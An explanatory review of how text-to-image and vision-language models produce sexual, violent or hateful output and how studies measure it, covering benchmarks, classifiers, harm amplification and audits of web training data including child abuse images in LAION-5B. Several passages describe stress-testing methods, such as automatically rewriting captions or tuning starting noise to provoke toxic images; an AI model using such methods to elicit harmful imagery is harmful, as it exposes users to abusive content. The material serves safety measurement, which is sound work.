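# Toxic content generation in text-to-image and visual-language models: how it arises and how it is measured

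## How image and text generators work, and what counts as toxic output

Toxic content generation is the production of offensive text, or of sexual, violent or hateful imagery, by AI models that draw pictures from written prompts or write text about pictures. Many studies of image generators call such output "unsafe" instead. Users request some of this output, but models also produce it from harmless input. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *ToViLaG* that simple input filters therefore fall short, because a filter that searches prompts for sensitive words finds none in harmless input.

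In March 2024, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, reported one such case to the US Federal Trade Commission in a letter about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. According to O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, Jones gave the example of the prompt "car accident". The tool added a sexually objectified woman to some of the pictures, though the prompt did not mention one. O'Brien gives no figure for how often this happened.

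A better-documented example comes from models that work in the opposite direction, from picture to text. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) gave six models pictures of people at work (accountants, plumbers, surgeons) with neutral requests, such as to list five keywords describing the person. Most answers were harmless, but BakLLaVA, an open model, used "lazy", "ugly" and "unprofessional" disproportionately often for pictures of obese Latino people. The pictures were synthetic, which made it possible to change only the person's apparent race, gender or build and keep the scene the same. In a smaller test on 4,934 real images, labelled for race, gender and age but not for build, BakLLaVA again had the highest toxicity, so synthetic pictures alone do not explain the insults.

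### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Most of those in the research literature are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Wang and colleagues describe three parts of Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers; a U-Net, a network that estimates the noise; and an autoencoder, which compresses and expands pictures.

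Training works on pairs of pictures and captions. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a latent, a small grid of numbers that stands for it. The training program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the latent, in an amount that depends on a step number $t$, and the result is a noisy latent $z_t$. The text encoder $\tau$ turns the caption $x$ into vectors. The U-Net, written $\epsilon_\omega$, receives all of this and outputs its estimate of the noise. Training then adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

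$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\omega(z_t, t, \tau(x)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

This is the average squared difference between the noise that went in and the noise that the network estimated.

To generate an image, the program starts with a latent of pure random noise. The text encoder converts the user's prompt into vectors, which the U-Net uses to estimate the noise in the latent. The program removes part of that noise, then repeats the estimate and removal, usually dozens of times, using the prompt's vectors at every step. The autoencoder's decoder then converts the cleaned latent into pixels.

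The formula measures only how well the model fits the training pictures and their captions, not whether a picture is acceptable. The model can therefore learn any association in that material between ordinary words and sexualised or violent images. This may explain the "car accident" pictures, but it is only a guess, because OpenAI has not published the training data of DALL-E 3, the model behind Copilot Designer.

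The same prompt gives a different picture for each draw of starting noise, so toxic output typically turns up in some pictures and not in others, and studies generate several per prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the noise by keeping the model's weights and the prompt fixed. A typical prompt described a woman holding a cellphone. The study adjusted only the noise, to raise the score from PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. Changing the noise alone was therefore enough to turn an everyday scene into a sexualised one, although these are not rates for everyday use, because ordinary users get random noise rather than tuned noise.

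Newer generators follow the same scheme with different components. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, instead of a U-Net. Its text encoder is an existing language model whose weights stay frozen while the rest of the system is trained. Both the generator's own training images and the text used to train the encoder therefore shape this kind of model.

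### From a picture to text

An image-to-text model writes a caption for a picture or answers a question about it. It usually combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It turns the picture into a series of vectors. The language model receives these vectors alongside the user's question, much as if they were extra words, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In training, the model learns to assign a high probability $p(y_i \mid \tau(x), y_{<i})$ to each token $y_i$ of the correct caption, where $\tau(x)$ is now the encoded picture and $y_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before $y_i$.

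The model usually picks each token at random from the more likely ones, so it can write many different captions for one picture. Wang and colleagues sampled ten captions per picture. They limited the choice at each step to the 50 most likely tokens, then narrowed it to those that together carried 90% of the probability. Howard and colleagues generated more than 57 million answers because the insults were so rare that a small sample would have missed most of them. Outputs this rare still occur when a company serves millions of pictures a day.

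### Models that do both

A unified multimodal model understands and generates both text and images. Examples in *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) include GPT-5, Gemini and the open models Janus-Pro and BAGEL. The paper sorts such models by how they generate output. An autoregressive model writes image tokens in sequence, as it writes words, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. A diffusion-style model fills in both text and image tokens over repeated passes, in no fixed order. A hybrid model writes text token by token but produces images by removing noise.

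Lee and colleagues describe any task for such a model by the number of input images, input texts, output images and output texts, in that order. Drawing from a prompt is (0, 1, 1, 0), and answering a question about a photograph is (1, 1, 0, 1). Editing a picture on instruction is (1, 1, 1, 0), and merging two pictures into one is (2, 1, 1, 0). A plain text-to-image model cannot do the last two tasks. They make harmless input harder to define, because a harmless picture and a harmless instruction can be toxic in combination.

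### What counts as toxic

For text, studies mostly rely on a tool to define toxicity. Wang and colleagues and Howard and colleagues both use the Perspective API, a Google service that scores how likely a passage is to be toxic, with separate scores for categories such as insults and attacks on identity. There is no such default for images, and each group of researchers has drawn up or adopted its own list of what counts as toxic. For example, *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) bases its list on recent regulations and the user policies of companies that offer image generators.

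| Study | Kinds of image that count as toxic or unsafe |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | pornographic; bloody; violent |
| Li and colleagues | sexual; hate; humiliation; violence; illegal activity; disturbing |
| Friedrich and colleagues | hate, humiliation or harassment; violence, harm or cruelty; sexual content; nudity; criminal planning; weapons or substance abuse; self-harm; animal cruelty; disasters or emergencies |

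The differences are large enough to change results. Weapons made up 37.5% of everything that Friedrich and colleagues' classifier flagged in the training pictures they examined, but the 2023 list has no category for weapons or hateful symbols. The same word can also mean different things in different papers. The "violent" pictures of Wang and colleagues are 11,659 photographs of protests, more than half of their 21,559 toxic images, so "violent" there means something close to "shows a protest". Lee and colleagues keep two lists, with seven categories for images and nine for text.

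Sexualised pictures are particularly hard to classify because many contain no nudity. A picture of a clothed woman in a sexualised pose is not pornographic, though a broader rule about sexual content might cover it. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore added a second measure to their yes-or-no classifier, the share of the visible person that is bare skin below the face. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), a study of Stable Diffusion, used a classifier's graded score for "sexy". Pictures from the prompt "woman from the UK" averaged 0.11, and those for Latin American women reached 0.63. A count of pornographic images could miss much of that gap.

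Toxicity is also a narrower category than harm. Li and colleagues treat fairness and privacy as separate domains. Howard and colleagues found that some models described Latino workers as migrants or Indian people as having grown up in poverty. These stereotypes contain no offensive words and may receive a low toxicity score.

### Unsafe is not the same as illegal

When a study reports that some percentage of a model's pictures were unsafe, it means that a particular classifier flagged them under a particular policy. Friedrich and colleagues state that the rules of their four classifiers define "unsafe" in their study. The share of pictures flagged in the same set ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, depending on the classifier. Much of what such policies cover, such as adult nudity, is lawful in many countries.

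Illegal imagery, such as child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of real people made without their consent, is a separate matter. Friedrich and colleagues neither trained nor tested on it, and could not lawfully have done so. They warn against treating their figures as evidence that any model produces illegal content. Showing that would require purpose-built, legally compliant tests and review by qualified experts. If a company aims its safeguards only at illegal content, its model can comply with the company's own policy and still score badly on a nine-category list.

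### Propensity, susceptibility and the difference between a model and a product

Propensity is how often a model produces toxic content from harmless input. Susceptibility is how often it does so when the input is itself toxic. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Both terms come from Wang and colleagues, who also use "susceptibility" for the degree to which toxic training data makes a model worse. The "car accident" pictures are examples of propensity, as are the findings of *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), in which models marketed as trained only on safe-for-work data produced sexualised pictures although nobody had tried to get around their safeguards. Provocative prompts fall between harmless and toxic input, because a text classifier rates them harmless but they tend to produce toxic images.

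Such measurements also depend on whether the test covers a model alone or a finished product. Companies commonly add external filters, which check the prompt or the output and can be switched on or off. Stable Diffusion came with one that replaces a flagged picture with a black rectangle. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man*, black rectangles appeared only with prompts about women from Latin American countries, where the filter had withheld pictures the model had generated. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful results as Copilot Designer users, although both products relied on DALL-E 3, because OpenAI and Microsoft had added different safeguards. Refusals can also lower measured toxicity. Howard and colleagues measured less toxicity in GPT-4o than in the open models, and attributed part of the difference to GPT-4o's refusal to answer when shown people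 from certain groups. A low score for a commercial product may therefore reflect its filters more than its model.

### A short history

Research on toxic output began with text. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing how readily language models produce toxic language, which they called "toxic degeneration". Capable image generators reached the public in 2022, and prompt sets for them soon followed. HEIM, a broad test of image generators, used prompts from an early set, I2P, to measure toxicity; Li and colleagues later criticised I2P for using prompts without quality control. In 2023 Wang and colleagues introduced ToViLaG, which they used to test both image-to-text and text-to-image models, with starting formulas borrowed from the work on language models. Larger sets followed. T2ISafety has 70,000 prompts and 68,000 hand-labelled images, and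 UniSAFE, from March 2026, has 6,802 test cases across seven combinations of text and image. Two months later Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 released models and ran a controlled experiment, repeatedly training the same model on image collections that differed in size and in how many unsafe images they held.

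## Propensity on harmless prompts and susceptibility to toxic ones

How often a model produces toxic images depends on the prompts that people give it. Friedrich and colleagues make this explicit in their definition of the unsafe rate:

$$q_G(\theta;\pi)=\Pr_{t\sim\pi,\;y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid t)}\left[\,G(y)=1\,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a probability distribution over prompts. A program draws a prompt $t$ from $\pi$, the model $f_\theta$ generates an image $y$ from it, and the judge $G$ marks the image as unsafe (1) or safe (0). The unsafe rate is the probability that $G$ marks the image as unsafe.

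Propensity and susceptibility are the same rate for two separate groups of prompts. If $h(t)=0$ for a harmless prompt and $h(t)=1$ for a toxic one, then

$$\text{propensity } p=\Pr[\,G(y)=1\mid h(t)=0\,],\qquad \text{susceptibility } s=\Pr[\,G(y)=1\mid h(t)=1\,].$$

Both rates therefore depend on how researchers judge the prompt as well as the image, and they judge prompts in different ways. Wang and colleagues call a prompt non-toxic if the Perspective API gives it a toxicity probability below 0.5. Friedrich and colleagues sort prompts by subject, with nine unsafe categories. The two methods can classify the same prompt differently because the Perspective API detects offensive language, and a politely worded request for a gruesome picture may contain none.

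### Safe and unsafe prompts in one test

Friedrich and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of the two rates. They gave the same 10,000 prompts to seven versions of one model, which differed only in their training images, and generated one image per prompt. The set had 1,000 safe prompts and 1,000 for each of nine unsafe categories.

| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe images from 1,000 safe prompts | Unsafe rate on 9,000 unsafe prompts |
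|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 12 | 18.3% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 9 | 22.8% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 10 | 28.2% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 5 | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 6 | 23.8% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 15 | 29.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 14 | 26.0% |

The rate rises with the share of unsafe training images when prompts are unsafe, but stays near 1% when they are safe. The safe-prompt results show no pattern, since the lowest count (5) and the highest (15) both come from models with 9.6% unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that people who write harmless prompts would not notice the difference in training data.

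That conclusion holds only for large differences. With 1,000 images per model, a standard significance test would miss a true rise from 1% to 2% about half the time, and a doubling matters to a service that generates millions of pictures. Friedrich and colleagues consider the 1% rate comparable to the classifier's own error rate, so the true propensity could be well below 1%. The seven models together produced only 71 flagged images from safe prompts, so a person could check by hand how many were really unsafe.

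The rate on unsafe prompts is an average over very different subjects. Friedrich and colleagues looked at a random sample of 4,000 prompts, which should contain about 400 from each category. A late checkpoint of the model trained without unsafe images produced unsafe images for 154 nudity prompts (about 38%) but only 19 animal cruelty prompts (about 5%). A test with a larger share of nudity prompts would have shown a higher susceptibility for the same model.

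Whether a prompt produces an unsafe image also depends partly on the random starting noise. Friedrich and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 256 test prompts, using different starting noise each time. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and the other 40% did so only some of the time.

### From a test score to everyday use

If a share $w$ of all prompts is unsafe, the overall unsafe rate is a weighted average:

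$$q=(1-w)\,p+w\,s$$

The model trained on 7.9 million images, 1.2% of them unsafe, has a $p$ of 0.9% and an $s$ of 22.8%. Because 90% of the test prompts were unsafe, its overall rate was $0.1\times0.9\%+0.9\times22.8\%=20.6\%$. If only 1% of the prompts were unsafe, the rate would be $0.99\times0.9\%+0.01\times22.8\%$, or about 1.1%.

| Share of prompts that are unsafe | Overall unsafe rate | Share of the flagged images that come from harmless prompts |
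|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 80% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 26% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 4% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 0.4% |

The last column matters for reducing the number of toxic images in circulation. In the test, almost every flagged image came from an unsafe prompt. If 1% of prompts were unsafe, four out of five flagged images would come from harmless prompts, though some would be the classifier's false alarms. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their test puts models under stress and does not reflect typical use.

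The mix of prompts can change which model looks safer. The version with no unsafe training images scored better on the whole test, at 16.6% against 20.6%, but it produced 12 unsafe images from safe prompts, against 9 for the other version. At these rates, it would be the worse model wherever fewer than about 6% of prompts are unsafe, though this reversal is probably not real, because a difference of three images is well within chance. When most prompts are harmless, the comparison depends mainly on propensity, which this test measured with a tenth of its prompts.

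### Where test prompts come from

Harmless prompts usually come from collections of photo captions, such as COCO, which has more than 330,000 images with five human-written captions each. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 harmless prompts from COCO and a similar collection, Flickr30k, but used them to test detectors of fake images, not to look for toxic output. Captions are good for measuring what a model does with plain descriptions of everyday scenes, but they leave out much of what people type into image generators, such as art styles, invented characters and moods. Some are also toxic. Wang and colleagues ran the Perspective API over three caption collections and found 570 toxic captions in COCO, 233 in Flickr30k and 4,286 in CC12M, a larger set from the web.

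Prompts from real users are closer to actual use, but researchers have mostly searched for the unsafe ones. The best-known example is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) built it from Lexica, a website that collects pictures made with Stable Diffusion together with their prompts. They searched for 26 keywords covering seven subjects, including hate, violence and self-harm, and took the prompts of the top 250 pictures for each keyword. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

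Lexica's search compares the keyword with the picture, not the prompt's wording. I2P therefore consists largely of prompts that had already produced pictures resembling something inappropriate, however they were worded. The Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but when Schramowski and colleagues generated ten new images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, their classifiers marked 39% of the images as inappropriate. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

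These classifiers flag too many images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate a false-positive rate of roughly 9%, and after correcting for it, about a third of the images are still inappropriate. Selection is a bigger problem, because the search picked out prompts that had tended to produce inappropriate images with an earlier version of the same family of models. The 39% is therefore not a rate for Lexica users in general.

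Results on I2P also show that the measured rate of inappropriate images depends heavily on how a harmless prompt is defined. The Perspective API would classify 98.5% of I2P's prompts as harmless. Even if every image from the other 1.5% had been inappropriate, at least 38% of the images from the harmless prompts would have been too. Friedrich and colleagues measured about 1% on their safe prompts. The two studies used different models and judges, but they also defined "harmless" differently. Many I2P prompts imply violent or sexual pictures without using an offensive word, and a person sorting prompts by subject would classify these as unsafe.

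Other sets come from forums and templates. Leng and colleagues tested seven models on 1,184 unsafe prompts, most of which came from sets that Qu and colleagues had built in 2023:

- Lexica (404 prompts). This set came from searches for 66 keywords taken from content policies, research and lists by anti-hate organisations. It represents what some users really typed, but only where it matched a keyword.
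- 4chan (500). These are posts from an anonymous message board that the Perspective API rated as toxic and that have the sentence structure of a photo caption. Qu and colleagues kept the posts that best matched the pictures generated from them. The language is authentic, but nobody wrote these posts as image prompts.
- Template (30). Here one fixed sentence about a person has a gap for an unsafe phrase. The requests are direct and easy to compare, but they have almost no variety. Leng and colleagues added a version of each in longer, more natural sentences.
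- I2P (220). This is a sample of prompts whose pictures a classifier had already flagged.

The choice of prompt set can change a model's score about tenfold. In one test, Leng and colleagues removed the pictures that a separate classifier flagged as unsafe and scored the rest. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had an unsafe rate of 2.7% on the forum posts and 27.7% on the template prompts. For VILA-U, a unified multimodal model, the figures were 36.9% and 55.3%. VILA-U's unsafe rate was therefore almost 14 times Stable Diffusion's on the forum posts, but only about twice as high on the template prompts.

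T2ISafety, the largest of the newer sets, draws on five public collections of prompts from users of image and video generators. Li and colleagues removed duplicates and meaningless entries, then had several language models sort the prompts by category and vote on the result. Of the 70,000 prompts that remained, the test uses 1,787 for toxicity, or about 300 for each of the six categories. Some are mild, such as a sample prompt in the violence category that describes a cat fighting a dog.

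Among the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested, the share of unsafe images ranged from 17.4% for SDXL to 63.7% for VILA-U. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had 43.2%, close to its 39% on I2P, although the two tests used different judges. Using equal numbers of prompts per category makes the categories easy to compare, but users presumably do not ask for hateful, sexual and disturbing pictures equally often, so the average does not represent any actual group of users.

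None of these sets gives the share of unsafe prompts in ordinary use, $w$ in the formula above. The prompts in I2P and the Lexica set came from searches for unsafe material, and Li and colleagues chose the proportions in theirs. Friedrich and colleagues took a substantial portion of their prompts from platforms such as Civitai, where people share image models and pictures, and regard these as evidence of real user behaviour. But they also chose how many safe and unsafe prompts to include.

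The 1% in the worked example is therefore an assumption. The real share must vary between services and is probably higher on a hobbyists' site than in an office program. A company could estimate it from its own logs, but a text classifier alone would not be enough, as I2P shows.

### Toxic and provocative prompts in six early models

Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to compare models on both kinds of input. They tested six image generators from 2021 and 2022 on 21,805 toxic captions and 902 provocative prompts, generating ten images per prompt. The figures below are the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic image. These figures are higher than the share of toxic images would be, so they are not comparable with the rates of Friedrich and colleagues.

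| Model | Toxic prompts | Provocative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 8.1% | 44.7% |
| DALLE-Mage | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| OFA | 19.1% | 37.0% |
| LAFITE | 21.5% | 27.4% |
| CLIP-GEN | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | 23.3% | 100% |

CogView2 had the lowest rate on toxic prompts and the highest on provocative ones, apart from Stable Diffusion. CLIP-GEN showed the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's response to openly toxic input does not predict its response to input that looks harmless. They also designed WInToRe, a score that accounts for the toxicity of the input.

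Stable Diffusion's rate is 100% because every prompt in the set was selected for having already produced toxic images with that model, so the figure doesn't measure how it responds to harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues began with 10,000 non-toxic captions written by BLIP, an image-to-text model. They used an automated search to rewrite the captions so that Stable Diffusion would be more likely to produce toxic images. They then generated ten images from each rewritten caption and kept the 902 captions that had produced toxic ones.

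For the other five models, the provocative prompts measure how often prompts tuned to Stable Diffusion also work on another model, which is narrower than propensity. The rates ranged from 7% to 45%, so the prompts' effect did not depend only on a quirk of Stable Diffusion. A shared text encoder does not explain the pattern either, because CLIP-GEN and LAFITE both build on CLIP, as Stable Diffusion does, and had the lowest rates of the five.

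It is unclear how harmless the prompts were. Elsewhere in the study, Wang and colleagues used BLIP to caption their toxic images. If the 10,000 starting captions also came from those images, many may have described pornographic or bloody scenes in clean words. Running the six models on the captions before they were rewritten would show how much toxicity the search added.

The toxic prompts have a different weakness. About three quarters are ordinary COCO captions in which a language model replaced a noun and a verb with offensive words. These captions are rude but may not describe anything a picture could show. The judges looked only for pornography, violence and blood, so a model could respond to an insult with a hateful caricature and still pass. This may be why the rates are so low. On I2P, where almost no prompt is offensive as text, Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures far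 more often. The left-hand column of the table probably reflects how these models handle swear words more than how they handle requests for toxic pictures.

### When the image is more harmful than the prompt

A yes-or-no label suits prompts that are clearly harmless or clearly toxic, but many are neither. A prompt for a photograph of a model on a beach, seen from behind, might reasonably yield a swimsuit picture, while an explicit one would go well beyond the request. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, deal with such cases by comparing the image with its own prompt. If $H$ is a score for how harmful a text or an image is, harm amplification occurs when

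$$H(i)>H(t)+\tau$$

where $t$ is the prompt, $i$ the image and $\tau$ a margin that the operator of the system chooses. An explicit image from an equally explicit prompt adds to a model's susceptibility but does not count as amplification. A mildly suggestive prompt that yields an explicit image does count.

Texts and images need different classifiers, so a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from the other. Hao and colleagues propose three ways to address this problem.

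The distribution method needs a lot of data. Hao and colleagues took 497,157 prompts from people trying out generative models in-house and generated four images for each with Stable Diffusion 2.1, without filters. They divided the prompts into five bands by text score and found the image score that 95% of the images in each band stayed below. A straight line through these five values gives the threshold for each band, and an image above its threshold counts as amplified. This avoids comparing text and image scores directly. But about 5% of the reference images lie above the threshold by construction, so the method can identify unusual images but cannot measure how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 itself amplifies harm.

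The bucket method divides both scores into the same five bands and counts an image as amplified if it falls in a higher band than its prompt. It needs no reference data, but it works only if the two classifiers use similar scales.

The embedding method needs no safety classifier. It uses CLIP, which turns texts and images into vectors in a shared space. The score of a prompt or image is its average cosine similarity to 15 words for sexual or violent content. Amplification means that the image's score exceeds the prompt's by more than the margin.

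Hao and colleagues tested the methods on 1,125 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find failures in image generators. Five or six trained raters judged each prompt and each image separately. A pair counted as a true case if a larger share of raters objected to the image than to the prompt. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that a method flagged.

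| Method | Sexual: precision | Sexual: recall | Violent: precision | Violent: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Bucket | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Embedding | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The two methods with dedicated classifiers work well for sexual content, but no method works well for violence. More than half of the distribution method's violence flags were wrong, and the bucket method missed almost half of the true cases. Hao and colleagues suspect that weaker classifiers or inconsistent ratings are responsible. The standard for a true case may also contribute, since a single extra objection among five raters is enough to meet it. Precision would probably be lower in everyday use, where true cases are rarer than in a contest for finding failures.

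Hao and colleagues also used the raters' judgments to compare images of women with images of men. Images of women were significantly more often sexualised beyond what the prompt called for, but there was no significant difference in violence.

They then tried to trace individual cases to particular words. "Person venting frustration" produced a picture with a splatter of blood, and a map of which words had influenced which pixels linked the blood mainly to "frustration". "Black gay man" produced a shirtless man, but the map did not explain why he was shirtless. So they kept the starting noise fixed and changed one word at a time. Changing the word for race left the sexualisation about the same, but changing the word for sexual orientation reduced it markedly. This test used only one prompt, but it suggests that a single neutral word can carry a sexual association.

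Schramowski and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale. They prompted Stable Diffusion with a nationality followed by "body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed exposed genitalia, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. They deliberately chose an ambiguous prompt, so some bare skin is to be expected, but the ambiguity does not explain the gap between countries.

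A low average propensity can hide prompts like these. If one safe prompt in a hundred failed three times out of four and the other 99 never failed, the average would be 0.75%, within the range that Friedrich and colleagues measured on their safe prompts.

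## How unsafe training images raise unsafe output

A model's output depends on its training images as well as its prompts, and the largest public collections of training images come from the web. The non-profit LAION published the best-known ones, including LAION-5B, a list of 5.86 billion links to images, each with the description from its web page. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), LAION took the links and descriptions from the archives of Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied public websites since 2008. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B.

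### What audits found in web collections

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined an earlier and smaller collection, LAION-400M. They found pornography, depictions of rape, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes. Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, measured how common hateful captions were. They drew 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. An open-source language tool, pysentimiento, gave each caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it targeted a particular group, and that it was aggressive. The hate content rate is the percentage of captions for which at least one of these exceeds a threshold $P$:

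$$\psi(P)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\max(p_{\text{hateful},i},\,p_{\text{targeted},i},\,p_{\text{aggressive},i})>P\right]$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for the smaller collection and 0.344% for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues describe this as an increase of nearly 12%. This relative figure is deliberately cautious because it compares the low end of the larger collection's confidence interval with the high end of the smaller collection's. The central estimates differ by 15%, which is only 46 more captions per 100,000.

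The cause may be looser filtering rather than size. LAION kept a picture only if CLIP rated its caption as a good enough match, and it lowered the required score from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and also that LAION may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl.

They also compared the captions with the pictures' safety scores, which LAION's own classifier assigns from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). About 6% of captions were probably hateful when the picture scored 0.5 or more, compared with 0.24% for the other pictures. But there are so many more safe pictures that about two thirds of the hateful captions belong to them, and a filter that checks only pictures would leave those captions in place.

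The most serious discovery was of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, which Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They relied mainly on tools such as PhotoDNA, which compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. To find uncatalogued material, Thiel also used classifiers and searched for pictures similar to the matches. The search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

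The effect of child abuse images in the training data on the models is uncertain. Before the Stanford report, researchers had thought that image generators produced abuse imagery by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children (Fortune, 2023). The report, as quoted by 404 Media, accepts that models can do this but says that the abuse images probably have some influence too. It says repeated copies of one picture are a particular problem because they reinforce the image of a specific victim.

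LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared its links and images with about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only material that those organisations already knew about. The fingerprints also matched only exact copies of a file, whereas PhotoDNA can recognise a resized picture. Thiel supplied 3,114 exact fingerprints, which produced only 1,714 matches, so the comparison may have missed some copies.

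Unsafe but mostly legal pictures were tens of thousands of times more common. For the stricter of two new versions, LAION removed pictures that scored above 0.45 on its classifier, which came to 176 million entries, or 3% of the collection. It chose that threshold by looking at samples, so 3% is a rough estimate of how much sexual material the original contained.

Filtered collections still contain pictures that would be unsafe under a broader policy. *MONET* (2026) is an open collection that draws partly on LAION. Its developers removed 1.29 million pictures that LAION had dropped and another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers flagged, together 2.1% of the pool. They then inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of some known explicit pictures and found nothing more to remove. Friedrich and colleagues later ran four other classifiers on 1.5 million photographs from the filtered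 collection. Each flagged between 0.9% and 3.4% of the photographs, and 6.1% were flagged by at least one. The classifiers flagged photographs that the filters had kept partly because *MONET*'s filters target explicit images, while some of the other classifiers also detect weapons and violence.

Datasets for training such classifiers can have the same problem. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset for training nudity detectors. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, NudeNet has more than 700,000 images, and over 120 of them showed identified or known victims. More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet.

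These audits cover only open collections. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so it is hard to tell how much current image generators rely on LAION. An audit also cannot measure how unsafe images affect a model, because that requires training the same model with and without them.

### One model and seven training sets

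Friedrich and colleagues did this with their seven models of 1.2 billion parameters each. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators and provided some of the computing power. The company has a commercial interest in how people judge the safety of image models. The group has released its models, test images and safety labels to researchers so that they can check the results.

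The training images came from three public sets of AI-generated pictures, made mostly with FLUX and partly with Midjourney, another image generator. LlavaGuard, a classifier that applies a nine-category policy, flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million pictures, a contamination rate of 1.2%. The other three classifiers flagged 1.7%, 2.4% and 12.8%. The percentages below are LlavaGuard's.

Friedrich and colleagues made seven training sets from this pool. One was the whole pool, and another left out every flagged picture. They made two more by adding copies of the flagged pictures until these made up 5% and 9.6% of the set. Another two were samples of 1 million and 100,000 pictures that kept the original 1.2% share of flagged pictures. The last combined all 96,000 flagged pictures with enough safe ones to make 1 million. Everything else stayed the same, including the text encoder and the length of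 training. They then used LlavaGuard to classify the 10,000 test images from each model.

Each model trained for 100,000 steps with 256 pictures per step, or 25.6 million pictures counting repeats. The fourth column below shows how many times training used an unsafe picture, which is this total multiplied by the contamination rate.

| Training images | Contamination rate | Different unsafe images | Uses of unsafe images in training | Unsafe rate of output |
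|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 310,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 96,000 | 1.3 million | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 2.5 million | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 310,000 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,210 | 310,000 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 2.5 million | 26.2% |

Across the four large training sets, the rate of unsafe output rises with the share of unsafe images, but by less and less. Going from 0% to 1.2% unsafe images adds 4.1 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% adds only 0.9. Most of the unsafe output remains even when the training set contains no unsafe images.

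This result could be circular, because LlavaGuard both labelled the training images and judged the output. The other three classifiers measure different unsafe rates but give the same order. Their rates rise by 1.8, 2.8 and 3.6 percentage points as contamination increases from 0% to 1.2%.

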